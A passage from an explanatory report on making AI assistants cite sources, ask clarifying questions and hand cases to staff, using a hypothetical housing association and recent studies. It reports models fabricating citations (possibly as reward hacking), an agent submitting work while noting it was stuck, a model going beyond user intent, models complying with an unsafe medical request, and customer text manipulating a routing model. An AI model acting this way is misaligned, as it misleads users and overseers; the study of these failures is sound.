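The researchers then put the answers through a "claim funnel". A model picked out the sentences that made a checkable clinical claim. A program checked whether each claim had a citation and whether the quotation appeared in the cited section. Finally, a judging model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each claim as fully supported, partly supported, unsupported or contradicted by the quotations. The researchers gave it only the question, the claim and the quotations, because they wanted to know whether a reader could verify the claim without opening the guideline.

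The table gives the percentage of each model's claims that remained after each stage. The last column adds claims for which a later search found the missing evidence.

| Model | Has a citation | Quotation is verbatim | At least partly supported | Fully supported | Fully supported after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
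| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 66.8 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 60.3 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 36.4 | 86.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 36.3 | 81.6 |
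| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 50.7 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Eleven of the fourteen models attached a genuine quotation to at least 90% of their claims. The other three, all small models, often failed to attach citations to individual claims. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 added uncited summaries, and GLM-4.7 Flash sometimes cited nothing. An operator who wants to save money with a small model should first test whether it cites each claim.

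When the stronger models' claims failed, they mostly failed the last check, which was whether the quotation supported the whole claim. The best four models fully supported 72% to 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 gave a verbatim quotation for 98.0% of its claims but fully supported only 37.1%. In one answer, it recommended talking to a pregnant patient about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the week.

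Long sentences explain part of the shortfall, since they contain more details to support. About half of Opus 5's quoted claims had 35 words or more. Its quotations fully supported 28% of those, compared with 59% of its claims under 25 words. But GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 81% of its own short claims, so Opus 5 would still have trailed even if its claims had been shorter.

The wording of the prompt also affects how often quotations fully support their claims. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes", instead of just a short passage, quotations grew about 27% longer and full support rose for thirteen of the fourteen models. Opus 5 reached 54.0%, GPT-5.4 reached 88.2% and GPT-5 mini reached 88.6%. Some of Opus 5's gain may be chance, because its score under the original prompt varied from 37.1% to 43.4% over three runs. An operator can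 make this change in a minute, so it is worth trying before more complex methods.

These percentages also depend on the judge. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with it on 91% and 89% of them. Whenever they disagreed, the judge had been stricter. Both accepted all 30 sampled claims that the judge had passed as fully supported. That is reassuring if the judge is used as a gate, though 30 claims are too few to rule out an error rate of several percent. A different judge, Grok 4.3, was stricter still, finding full support for 30% of Opus 5's quoted claims, where DeepSeek V4 Flash had found it for 38%.

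The test was also close to a best case, because the questions came from the guidelines and so each had an answer there. The housing association's tenants will ask things that no policy covers.

### Partial support and fabrication

When a quotation supports only part of a claim, the quoted evidence is incomplete, but support for the rest may still be in the document. Opus 5's 37.1% therefore doesn't mean that it made up the other 62.9%.

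The claim that the decorating allowance has a 28-day deadline could turn out in three ways. If the next sentence of the guide sets that deadline, the claim is sound and the model just stopped copying too soon. If the guide sets a deadline of 14 days, the model made an ordinary error by misreading its source. If nothing the model read gives a deadline, and it had no reliable knowledge of one, the 28 days is a fabrication. The record looks the same in all three cases, so only a search of the documents can distinguish them.

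When a claim went beyond its quotation, Zhang and colleagues had a model search the sections the answering model had read and copy out a passage containing the missing detail. A program then checked that the passage was genuine. For Opus 5, this worked for 316 of 345 claims and raised the share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. The 85.1% may be slightly too high, because the model that found each new passage also decided that it filled the gap.

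The search failed for the other 29 claims, about 4% of Opus 5's total. These are the most likely to be fabricated, although some may have been true facts from its training, and the search may have missed others. A gate that deleted every claim without full support would have removed 414 of Opus 5's 658 claims to catch these 29.

Some partly supported claims are misleading even though the model added no new fact. Zhang and colleagues found 40 claims by Opus 5 that made a recommendation sound stronger than the quotation did, and nine that applied it to too many patients. A housing assistant would make the first mistake if it told a tenant "we will pay" when the policy read "we may pay compensation". The judge's instructions should therefore mention words such as "may", "must", "usually" and "only".

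Careful authors also overstate their sources. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) required every figure in a set of published criteria to match a verbatim quotation from a fixed version of its source. Gozel recorded the quotations and their locations in a ledger, and software blocked publication until every entry passed. In the first draft, 5 of 15 claims failed, one because it contradicted its source and four because they were broader than the evidence. One figure also appeared in two places, credited to two different parts of an experiment, and nobody noticed until a program compared both with the source.

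Fifteen claims from one author are too few to show how common such errors are. But Gozel had read the sources and was under no deadline, so the association should expect similar errors in the leaflets and web pages its staff write from policies. A ledger would catch some of these errors before the assistant repeats them.

### Repairing a citation

The program should usually search for better evidence first, since most of the missing details in the medical test were in sections the model had already read. It should then check the new quotation in the same way as the old one, or it might support the 28-day deadline with a sentence about a different allowance. If the search finds nothing, the program can cut the claim back to "You can claim a £150 decorating allowance" and add that it found no deadline. If the quotation contradicts the claim, the program should drop the claim and record the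 case for staff.

*AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates a similar repair for answers that cite page numbers. It checks each claim against both the extracted text and an image of the cited page. If the page supports the claim, the citation stays. If not, the system searches up to two pages before and after, and moves the citation to a page that does support the claim. If it finds none, it removes the claim. When the text and the image plainly conflict, it keeps the claim and flags it.

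The researchers tested this on 928 citations, after deliberately making about two thirds of them wrong. Some of the wrong citations pointed to the wrong page, while others supported only part of the claim, carried an altered figure or accompanied a made-up claim. With models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the repair raised the share of correct citations from 34.3% to between 87% and 90% and kept about 92% of the correct claims. An existing method that could move citations but not remove claims reached only 50.3%.

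An operator can't expect a gain of that size, because the researchers chose the 34.3% starting point. When most citations are already right, the lost claims matter more. Suppose the association's assistant writes 1,000 page citations and 50 are wrong. At the rates in the test, the system would act on about 47 of the wrong ones and lose about 78 correct claims. It would be better for the system to flag doubtful claims for a second check than to delete them. Qian and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved in removals when the stakes are high.

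In a set of citation errors that models had made without prompting, the system also detected 97% to 99%. In every case it missed, the cited page supported part of the claim. When the system moved a citation, the new page matched the one known to hold the evidence only 51% to 59% of the time.

The page image made a large difference because many of the documents were scans. Given only the extracted text, the system wrongly rejected 44% to 49% of a set of sound citations, compared with 5% to 12% when it also had the image. Splitting each claim into smaller facts before checking it lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points. Since short claims did better in the medical test, it is probably safer to ask the model for short claims at the start than to split long ones afterwards.

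### Invented claims with real citations attached

Pinning can fail unnoticed if a model answers from a summary of the document rather than the document itself. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied three open-source research systems in which several models search the web, write notes and combine them into a report. It traced each unsupported sentence back through the notes to the step that introduced the error.

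In one case, a search tool's summary of web pages about a new US Space Force office included a commitment to share tracking data with civilian users, which none of the pages mentioned. Another model copied the commitment into its notes and attached links to the real articles. The model writing the final report then summarised the notes accurately and kept the links. A reader comparing the report with the notes would have found no error, and the links led to genuine articles about the right office.

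In another case, a model invented commands for scheduling a cloud computing service and cited the supplier's real manual. The final report left out the commands and mentioned the feature in general terms, which made the invention harder to spot.

Such cases were not the most common fault. In AI-Q, the system with the best citations, sources supported 58.7% of the claims that needed them. About 31% of the errors in its reports were invented or partly invented claims, and most of the rest were citation faults, such as missing links. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were inventions, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it. Hirsch and colleagues traced only 20 questions per system. Their automatic method agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of sentences, so the percentages are approximate.

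The researchers then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One gave the model that writes the final text extracts from the sources instead of another model's notes. The other instructed that model not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of supported claims from about 65% to 70%, a difference chance could produce in a test of this size. The share of citations that supported their sentence rose from 88% to 94% with the extracts and to 91% with the instruction.

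For the association, the safest rule is to quote only from original documents. If staff have a model turn the policies into a list of common questions, the assistant can use that list to find the right policy, but both the quotation and the text that the program searches must come from the policy itself.

### Asking for citations without supplying documents

Some operators tell the model to cite its sources but give it no documents to cite. A preregistered experiment, with predictions and analysis fixed in advance, suggests that this can make fabrication worse. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) had twelve open models answer 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine from memory. A third of the questions concerned well-known work, a third concerned obscure work, and a third had no correct citation.

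Nine of the models had received further training to follow instructions and answer helpfully, as most assistants have. When the prompt didn't mention citations, about 34% of their answers contained at least one fabricated citation. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, that rose to 74%. It was 45% when the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, so length explains only part of the rise. The models also gave more citations per answer when asked for them, which created more chances to invent one. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when Naboulsi accounted for this.

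The first three pretrained-only models that Naboulsi tested behaved differently from the trained assistants. Their fabrication rate fell from 9% to 1% when the prompt asked for citations, mainly because they rarely gave any. A fourth, added later, responded like the trained assistants.

Naboulsi suspected that training rewards answers that merely look well sourced. In support of this, a scoring program given only surface features, such as the number of citations, rated the further-trained model's answer higher in 86% of pairs. But the experiment didn't change any model's training, and a simpler explanation is that these models do what the prompt asks even when they can't do it honestly. Naboulsi tested models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, but none of the leading commercial ones.

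The experiment tested recall, whereas source-pinning supplies the passages. The experiment is still relevant to wording requests for sources, which should allow the answer "none". The association should also never judge an answer's quality by the number of citations.

### What pinning cannot settle

A claim from a wrong or outdated document, such as the old 28-day repairs policy, can still pass every check. Version numbers help only if someone marks the old version as withdrawn. The association can add a review date to each document and have the program warn staff when that date passes. It can also rank its documents so that a policy overrides a leaflet summarising it.

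Some correct answers have to be drawn from more than one passage. Whether a tenant may keep a dog, for example, might depend on a tenancy record that gives the type of tenancy and a pet policy that sets a rule for that type. The claim record needs a quotation from each, and the judge has to decide whether the conclusion follows from the two together. The assistant should show the tenant both quotations, so that the tenant can point out if the tenancy record is wrong.

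Models seem to make more mistakes when they combine sources. In the research systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, components that extracted or summarised a single document made errors in 1% to 15% of the items sampled. A component of AI-Q that summarised several search results at once made errors in 62%. The components ran on different models, so the number of documents may not be the only cause. Ordinary code should do any arithmetic a claim requires. If the rent account shows £590 a month and the letter gives a new rent of £612, the program can quote both figures and calculate the £22 increase.

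Strict pinning can also remove useful statements that no policy contains. If a tenant mentions a smell of gas, the assistant should tell them to leave the building and call the gas emergency line, even if the repairs policy covers only boilers. Zhang and colleagues exempted common knowledge from the need for a citation, along with questions, linking phrases and statements that no answer was found. But a model that applies such an exemption may accept an invented claim as background. The association could require a record for any sentence that contains a number, a date or an entitlement, and have a program enforce this for numbers and dates. Staff can write a short approved document of safety advice for the assistant to quote.

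A statement that the documents do not cover something has no passage to quote, so the program should write that statement, as in the reply about boiler compensation.

### Filling answers from database fields

Many of the facts tenants ask for, such as their rent balance or the date of their next repair appointment, are already stored in database fields. The program can look up the value and insert it into a sentence that staff have written, such as "Your next repair appointment is on [date]." The model only has to recognise which question the tenant is asking. It can't invent the date, because the program fills it in from the database.

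| | Quotation from a document | Value from a database field |
|---|---|---|
| What the model decides | What to claim and which words support it | Which field answers the question |
| What needs checking | The document, the words and the support | The tenant's identity, the field and whether it holds a value |
| Typical failure | The claim goes further than the quotation | A correct value answers a different question |
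| Preparation | Clean, current documents with identifiers | A maintained database and a sentence for each kind of question |
| Suitable for | Rules, conditions and exceptions | Balances, dates and appointments |

Filling in a value from a database field is safer when a suitable field exists, but a field rarely holds the conditions attached to a rule. If a tenant asks "How much do I owe?", the answer is a number from their account, but "Can you evict me for owing that?" requires an explanation from a policy, with its exceptions. The database can also be out of date, and a lookup can fail.

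The two methods can be combined. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that runs computing experiments and writes papers about them. The system first produces a plain account that tags every factual claim with a line in an experiment log, a score file or a reference. A program checks the tags, and a model looks for contradictions and exaggeration. The system rewrites or drops the claims that fail, and repeats these steps until the account stops improving. It then writes the paper using the numbers it has already checked.

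Meng and colleagues found that writing the final text could still introduce errors, for example when paraphrasing changed a sentence's meaning or a number was rounded wrongly, so they check every claim again afterwards. In an audit of 15 papers from each of five systems, none of ScientistOne's 337 references was invented, while the worst of the other systems invented 21% of its references. All 12 ScientistOne scores that they could check were reproducible, but one of its 15 papers described a method that did not match its code. The same team built ScientistOne and designed the audit. The audit also compared whole systems, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the tags.

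The association could build its rent answers in the same way. The program would fetch the balance and the date of the last payment, and the model would write two friendly sentences with placeholders for the figures. The program would then fill in the placeholders and reject any reply in which the model had typed a figure of its own. The wording would still need a check, since the same figure could appear in "You owe £85" or "You are £85 in credit".

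## Sending ambiguous cases to the user or a human reviewer

When the answer to a tenant's question about keeping a dog depends on their type of tenancy, the tenant can resolve the ambiguity by saying which type they have. Only someone with authority over the documents can settle a conflict or gap in them. For example, the repairs policy might give 28 days for mending a window while the tenants' handbook, also current, gives 14.

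An assistant wastes time if it confuses questions for the user with questions for a human reviewer. If it asks a tenant which policy applies, the tenant can only guess. If it sends staff a question about dogs without the type of tenancy, an officer has to write back and ask for it.

### Choosing between an answer, a question and a handoff

The illustrative housing association could have its software work through these steps in order:

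1. If staff always handle the topic, as with eviction, pass the case to them.
2. Look up anything the association already knows. The tenancy database may hold the type of tenancy, in which case nobody needs to ask.
3. List the plausible readings of the question and answer each one. If the answers agree, send the answer.
4. If the answers differ and the tenant can say which reading is right, either ask one question or answer under a stated assumption.
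5. If the sources conflict, or leave a gap that staff could fill, hand the case over.
6. Otherwise decline, and name someone who can help, such as the council for a question about council tax.

The scoring behind the confidence threshold, with 1 point for a right answer and a loss of L for a wrong one, also helps with step 4. Let q be the probability that the tenant meant the likeliest reading, and k the cost of asking, in the same points, including the risk that the tenant gives up. If the assistant always answers correctly once it has the right reading, answering immediately scores q − (1 − q) × L on average and asking scores 1 − k. Asking is therefore better when

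(1 − q) × (1 + L) > k

If q is 90% and k is 0.3, the assistant should answer when L is 1, because the left side is 0.2, which is less than k. When L is 9, the left side is 1.0, which is more than k, so the assistant should ask.

Stating the assumption lowers L, because a tenant who reads "This applies if you have a starter tenancy" can tell when it doesn't apply to them. If there are two short readings, the assistant can give both answers instead of asking. If it does ask, it should offer the choices and say where to look: "Do you have a starter tenancy or a full tenancy? It's on the first page of your agreement." If the reply doesn't settle the matter, the assistant should pass the case to staff rather than keep asking the tenant questions.

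### Whether models ask when they should

Doctors use the term premature closure for settling on a diagnosis before they have enough information. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, looked for the same fault in five models. They first removed the right option from half of 500 questions based on US medical licensing exams. On those questions, the models could abstain but usually picked a wrong option. Results were similar on 490 questions from African medical schools.

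They then used 861 conversations from HealthBench, for which physicians wrote scoring rules, and 191 requests that physicians designed to push a model into unsafe advice. Each cell shows how often the model committed to an answer when it shouldn't have, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a safety prompt.

| Model | Exam questions with no right option | Health conversations | Adversarial requests |
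|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64%, 42% | 21%, 16% | 74%, 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81%, 65% | 25%, 19% | 59%, 51% |
| Grok 3 | 75%, 29% | 24%, 16% | 90%, 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55%, 48% | 34%, 28% | 77%, 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78%, 53% | 45%, 38% | 91%, 82% |

The safety prompt helped every model on every test, but much of the problem remained. On exam questions that included a correct option, the prompt lowered accuracy by about one percentage point for four of the models and by more for Grok 3, which had improved the most.

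One adversarial request described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 went along with the plan under both prompts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

In the health conversations, models were much more careful when the problem might have been urgent. With the ordinary prompt, they gave advice without proper escalation in an average of 19% of the 180 conversations where the patient left out necessary details and there was possible urgency. In another 181, details were missing but nothing suggested danger, and the models answered without asking in 81%. This split matters more to a housing association than the overall average does. Most models will probably reply cautiously to a tenant who smells gas, but they probably won't ask for missing details when a tenant has a bland question about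 a dog.

The 81% could include sensible answers given under a stated assumption, because Handler and colleagues counted any direct answer in that group that didn't seek clarification. Their safety prompt for conversations told the models to recommend urgent care where needed and to express uncertainty, but never to ask a question, so the study provides little evidence about how well a plain instruction to ask would work. GPT-5.4 judged the responses for the main figures, but a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, mostly agreed with it.

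Handler and colleagues also checked for the opposite fault, asking for more information or escalating unnecessarily. With or without the safety prompt, the models did this in only 3.5% of the 250 conversations in which the patient had given enough information.

Models often recognise an ambiguity that they don't mention. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 had several readings. One was "Who played Annie?", a role that a different actress took in each film version. When asked whether such a question was ambiguous, most models correctly said it was, often 60% to 80% of the time. When given the questions to answer, the models nearly always answered them. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

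The models asked clarifying questions even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages. They were old models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates are a poor guide to current assistants. But the effect of the passages is worrying for retrieval-based systems, which give the model passages every time.

These results favour using a separate call only to check whether the question is ambiguous. That call will flag some clear questions as ambiguous, since most of the ten models were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones. *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), an online lesson on prompting, describes a more extreme case from a pilot study by Wagner. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model instructed to check the premises of each question, disputed 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound questions.

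### Agents that can ask for help

An agent, which works through a task in many steps using tools, has to decide repeatedly whether to ask for clarification. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks with three to five gaps in each. Of these gaps, 42% are missing details, 36% ambiguous requests and 22% contradictions. The agent can question a simulated colleague, who replies usefully only to questions aimed at one of the gaps.

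The researchers scored both kinds of mistake. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolved, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant. They combined the two as

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%. The results are for database tasks, where a task counts as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in three attempts.

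| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

The best of the four models solved only about one in ten programming tasks. The test is strict, because an agent fails if it leaves a single gap unresolved. Newer models have since replaced all four. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

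When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the task description for the database tasks, without letting it look at the database first, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Most gaps become visible only once work has started. The tenant's question about the dog also looks clear until the search returns a policy with two rules, so the association should check for ambiguity after retrieval as well as before.

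A model can be trained to ask better questions. The researchers gave an open model with 32 billion parameters 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap in the information, deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and added a bonus based on the share of gaps it found. Its precision and recall both rose. Training on database tasks also helped on programming tasks, and vice versa, though each test had only 30 tasks.

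A larger experiment tested which kinds of gaps in a task's instructions agents could fix by asking questions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and blurred or removed the goal, the context or the restrictions in each. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, inside four harnesses (the software that manages a model's input and tools), for 20,160 runs in all. With the restrictions removed, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs but kept to the intended restrictions in only 4.7%, and no run did both.

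The agents received no replies to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped. For every run in which the agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the average for the same task when the agent had full information. This estimate is optimistic, since real users give incomplete answers. Success rose by 24 points where the goal had been missing, but by only 3 points where the restrictions had been missing. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule that nobody has mentioned. The association therefore has to write down what its assistant may not do, because it can't rely on the assistant to ask.

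How often the agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. They asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. The operator's software can evidently change how often agents ask substantially.

### Triggers outside the model

The association can build four triggers into its code.

| Trigger | How it works | Who gets the case | Typical mistake |
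|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed topic | A word list or small classifier spots eviction, gas or threats of harm | Staff | "Gas bill" sets off the gas rule |
| Conflicting passages | The answerability check reports passages with different answers | Staff | One passage is only an exception to the other |
| Diverging readings | The model interprets the question several times and a program compares the results | The tenant | Every sample shares the same wrong reading |
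| The model's request | The model fills in a field saying what it needs to know | Whoever can supply it | The model leaves the field empty |

When a model gives different answers to the same question, the question may be ambiguous or the model may not know the answer. The program can check which by fixing one reading of the question and sampling again. If the answers now agree, the assistant should ask the user which reading they meant. If the answers still vary, it should abstain, because a clarifying question won't help. A confidence score is a poor substitute for this test. Wagner found that a model's confidence in its answer is some evidence of whether the answer is right but almost no evidence of whether the question was answerable.

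When a model asks for help, the request is worth honouring, but the experiments above show why escalation can't depend on such requests alone. A warning in the prompt may not make them dependable. In *LHAW* (2026), another test of agents, the prompt said that the task might lack critical information and told the agent to ask for it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that models still followed widely different strategies.

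A freeCodeCamp tutorial describes a support agent, built in a 24-hour contest, that handles tickets for HackerRank, Claude and Visa. An ordinary function outside the model uses tags and search scores to decide where each ticket goes. It always sends a lost card report to a person. A question about the weather gets a fixed, polite refusal, which keeps it out of the staff queue. The model answers only tickets that pass every test, including a minimum search score.

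The developer gives three reasons for keeping the model out of the routing decision. A customer can write text that gets a model to treat a fraud report as routine. A supplier's update can change how a model routes the same ticket, even if the operator's code stays the same. And a model that has to both decide whether to answer and write the answer tends to answer. The function used instead always gives the same result for the same inputs, and fifteen tests covered its branches.

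A predictable rule will still misroute a ticket that has the wrong tag, and a model supplies some of the tags. The agent came ninth of 1,349 entrants, but accuracy was its weakest area. The developer blames this on tuning the thresholds on ten labelled tickets. The patterns for detecting manipulation covered only English, but the tickets included a manipulation attempt in French and Spanish.

The function also sent a whole ticket to staff if any part of it was risky, even when four of the five requests in it were routine. The association should split such messages first, so that a tenant who mentions an eviction letter and asks for the office hours gets the hours immediately.

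### What the officer and the tenant receive

An officer should be able to decide a case without repeating the search. Here is an illustrative handoff for the broken window.

```
case:              4471
trigger:           conflicting passages
question:          "How long do you have to fix my broken window?"
passages found:    repairs-policy, version 7, section 5.1:
                   "We will repair broken windows within 28 days."
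                   tenant-handbook, version 4, section 3.2:
                   "We will repair broken windows within 14 days."
possible answers:  28 days, or 14 days
missing:           which document takes priority
tenant told:       conflict explained; reply by Thursday, 5 pm
```

The "missing" line matters most, because it states the decision the officer has to make. For an ambiguous question, the record would list the competing readings and the answer under each. The freeCodeCamp agent logs every ticket with its tags, search scores, file locations and the reason for the decision. This log is useful to someone auditing the system, but an officer would have to open each file to read it.

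Meanwhile the tenant should learn what is happening, when they will hear, and what they can do in the meantime:

> Two of our documents give different times for this repair, so I've passed your question to a housing officer. They will reply by 5 pm on Thursday (case 4471). If the window won't lock, please call the repairs line now.

The program should create the case before it sends this message and fill in the number and date itself. A model can write "I've passed this on" when no case exists, which is as much a fabrication as an invented deadline. The tenant may then wait days for a reply that isn't coming.

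### When the queue outgrows the staff

The association withholds answers to 200 of its 1,000 weekly questions. If a clarifying question settles 50 of those and the assistant declines another 50, the remaining 100 go to staff. At six minutes each, they take ten hours a week.

If officers have only eight hours a week, they finish 80 cases and 20 carry over. After ten weeks, 200 cases are waiting, and a tenant who joins the queue waits two and a half weeks.

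Exactly ten hours isn't enough either, because cases don't arrive evenly and officers can't save up the quiet hours. A standard queueing model gives the average wait for one officer, with cases arriving at random and handling times varying around the average:

average wait = handling time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of staffed time that the cases fill. With 12.5 staffed hours, u is 80% and the average wait is 24 minutes of staffed time. With 10.5 hours, u is about 95% and the average wait is two hours of staffed time, or roughly a working day if the officer spends about two hours a day on the queue. As u approaches 100%, the average wait grows without limit.

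The figure of 100 cases also depends on tenants answering the clarifying questions. If 25 of the 50 never reply and the association passes their cases to staff, the staff need another two and a half hours.

When the queue gets too long, the association can sort cases by deadline and possible harm, give new tenants an honest reply date, and decline low-stakes questions with a phone number. This is safer than lowering the confidence threshold so that the assistant answers more, which replaces a visible delay with wrong answers that nobody sees. The association should also check which questions fill the queue. If 30 of the 100 cases come from the conflict over windows, an officer who corrects the handbook saves three hours every week.

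### Needless questions and confirmations

An assistant that asks too many questions wastes tenants' time, and they may learn to ignore the useful ones. If the association made its ambiguity check stricter, and the assistant then also asked for clarification on 5% of the 800 questions it used to answer, it would ask 40 needless questions a week alongside the 50 useful ones.

An assistant can also ask for more information when it should say no, which *ClosureBench* (2026) measures as "excessive ask". For example, if a policy lists the only three sites with parking permits and the tenant lives elsewhere, the assistant already has enough information to say no. Prompts that encourage caution can make this problem worse. In *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a prompt to abstain reduced unfounded negative answers but also led models to withhold more well-founded ones.

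Agents that act on a user's behalf usually escalate by asking for confirmation before they act. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked before 91.0% of the actions that called for confirmation. For payments, changes to permissions and high-stakes messages, the figure was 99.9% to 100%. But an agent that asked before every click would score 100% on this measure, so evaluators also need to count needless requests. In its card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI included "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours it tracks.

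OpenAI estimates such rates by replaying real conversations with the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that these forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, which is close enough to spot a large change. The study left out conversations with file attachments, so the association would have to test those itself. Whenever it changes models, it could replay last month's questions and count how often the new model asks a question that officers consider unnecessary.

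OpenAI used to train a single policy on when to ask for confirmation into the model. Since GPT-5.4, it has trained models to follow a written policy that combines its own rules for high-risk actions with the developer's. A developer can therefore list the actions that need confirmation and leave out the rest.

Having a model ask the user for confirmation less often is safe only if it keeps to what the user asked for, and that varies between versions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6's successor, GPT-6 Astra, was better at staying within its authorised scope.

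### Reviewers who approve whatever they see

Human reviewers prevent fabrication only if they read the case. A full queue encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion. Reviewers who must clear 100 cases in eight hours, for example, have less than five minutes for each.

If the assistant attaches a draft answer to each of 100 cases and 90 of the drafts are right, an officer who approves them all unread will be right 90% of the time and finish early. The ten wrong answers will then reach tenants as the association's official answers. The approval rate is a poor way to detect this, because even a careful officer would approve 90 of the drafts.

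Even a careful reviewer, like the checking models in the Polish archive experiment, can judge only the evidence they are shown. An officer who sees only the 28-day passage has no reason to question a draft that says 28 days, so the handoff needs to include every passage that bears on the question.

To counter user inattention, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a feature called Watch Mode, which pauses the agent on sensitive sites, such as a bank or an email account, when the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. This checks that the user is present, but a user who is present can still click "yes" without reading. The card's confirmation figures measure how often the agent asked for confirmation, not how often a user caught a mistake.

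The association can make careless approval harder by leaving out the draft answer. An officer who has to choose between 28 and 14 days must at least look at the two passages. If drafts save too much time to give up, the association can plant some deliberately wrong ones and count how many the officers catch. Five a week would take half an hour of staff time and give 50 results in ten weeks, enough to tell an officer who catches most of them from one who catches few. The program must stop the planted drafts from reaching tenants.

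## What the patterns cost users and operators

Tenants can be as inattentive as officers who approve drafts without reading them. When an assistant declines, cites a source or asks a question, it has effects that accuracy figures don't measure. It can change how closely people look at its answers and how much they like using it, and it affects how long they wait and what the operator pays.

### Whether people notice an invented answer

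*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews earlier studies to examine how consumers treat invented advice from chatbots. It considers separately whether people doubt an answer, whether they check it, and whether they rely on it. All 18 studies in its main table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. Researchers therefore know more about how often people accept wrong answers than about why.

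General warnings seem to do little. In a trial by Kıyak and colleagues, included in the review, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not significantly affect whether they took its diagnostic advice. By contrast, Cabrera and colleagues found that describing where a system tends to fail helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. The illustrative housing association might therefore replace a general disclaimer with "This assistant sometimes misses exceptions in the schedules at the back of a policy."

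A model that performs well on its own may still leave users poorly informed. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Tested alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their ordinary resources.

Labels that express confidence or doubt have small effects on how accurate people think an answer is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American AI users a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated correct answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63, although the wrong drug answer recommended five times the proper starting dose. People shown a high-confidence indicator rated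 the answer 3.77 on average, and those shown a low-confidence indicator rated it 3.62. The effect was similar for right and wrong answers, so a label only helps if it matches how likely the answer is to be right.

### How people react to a refusal

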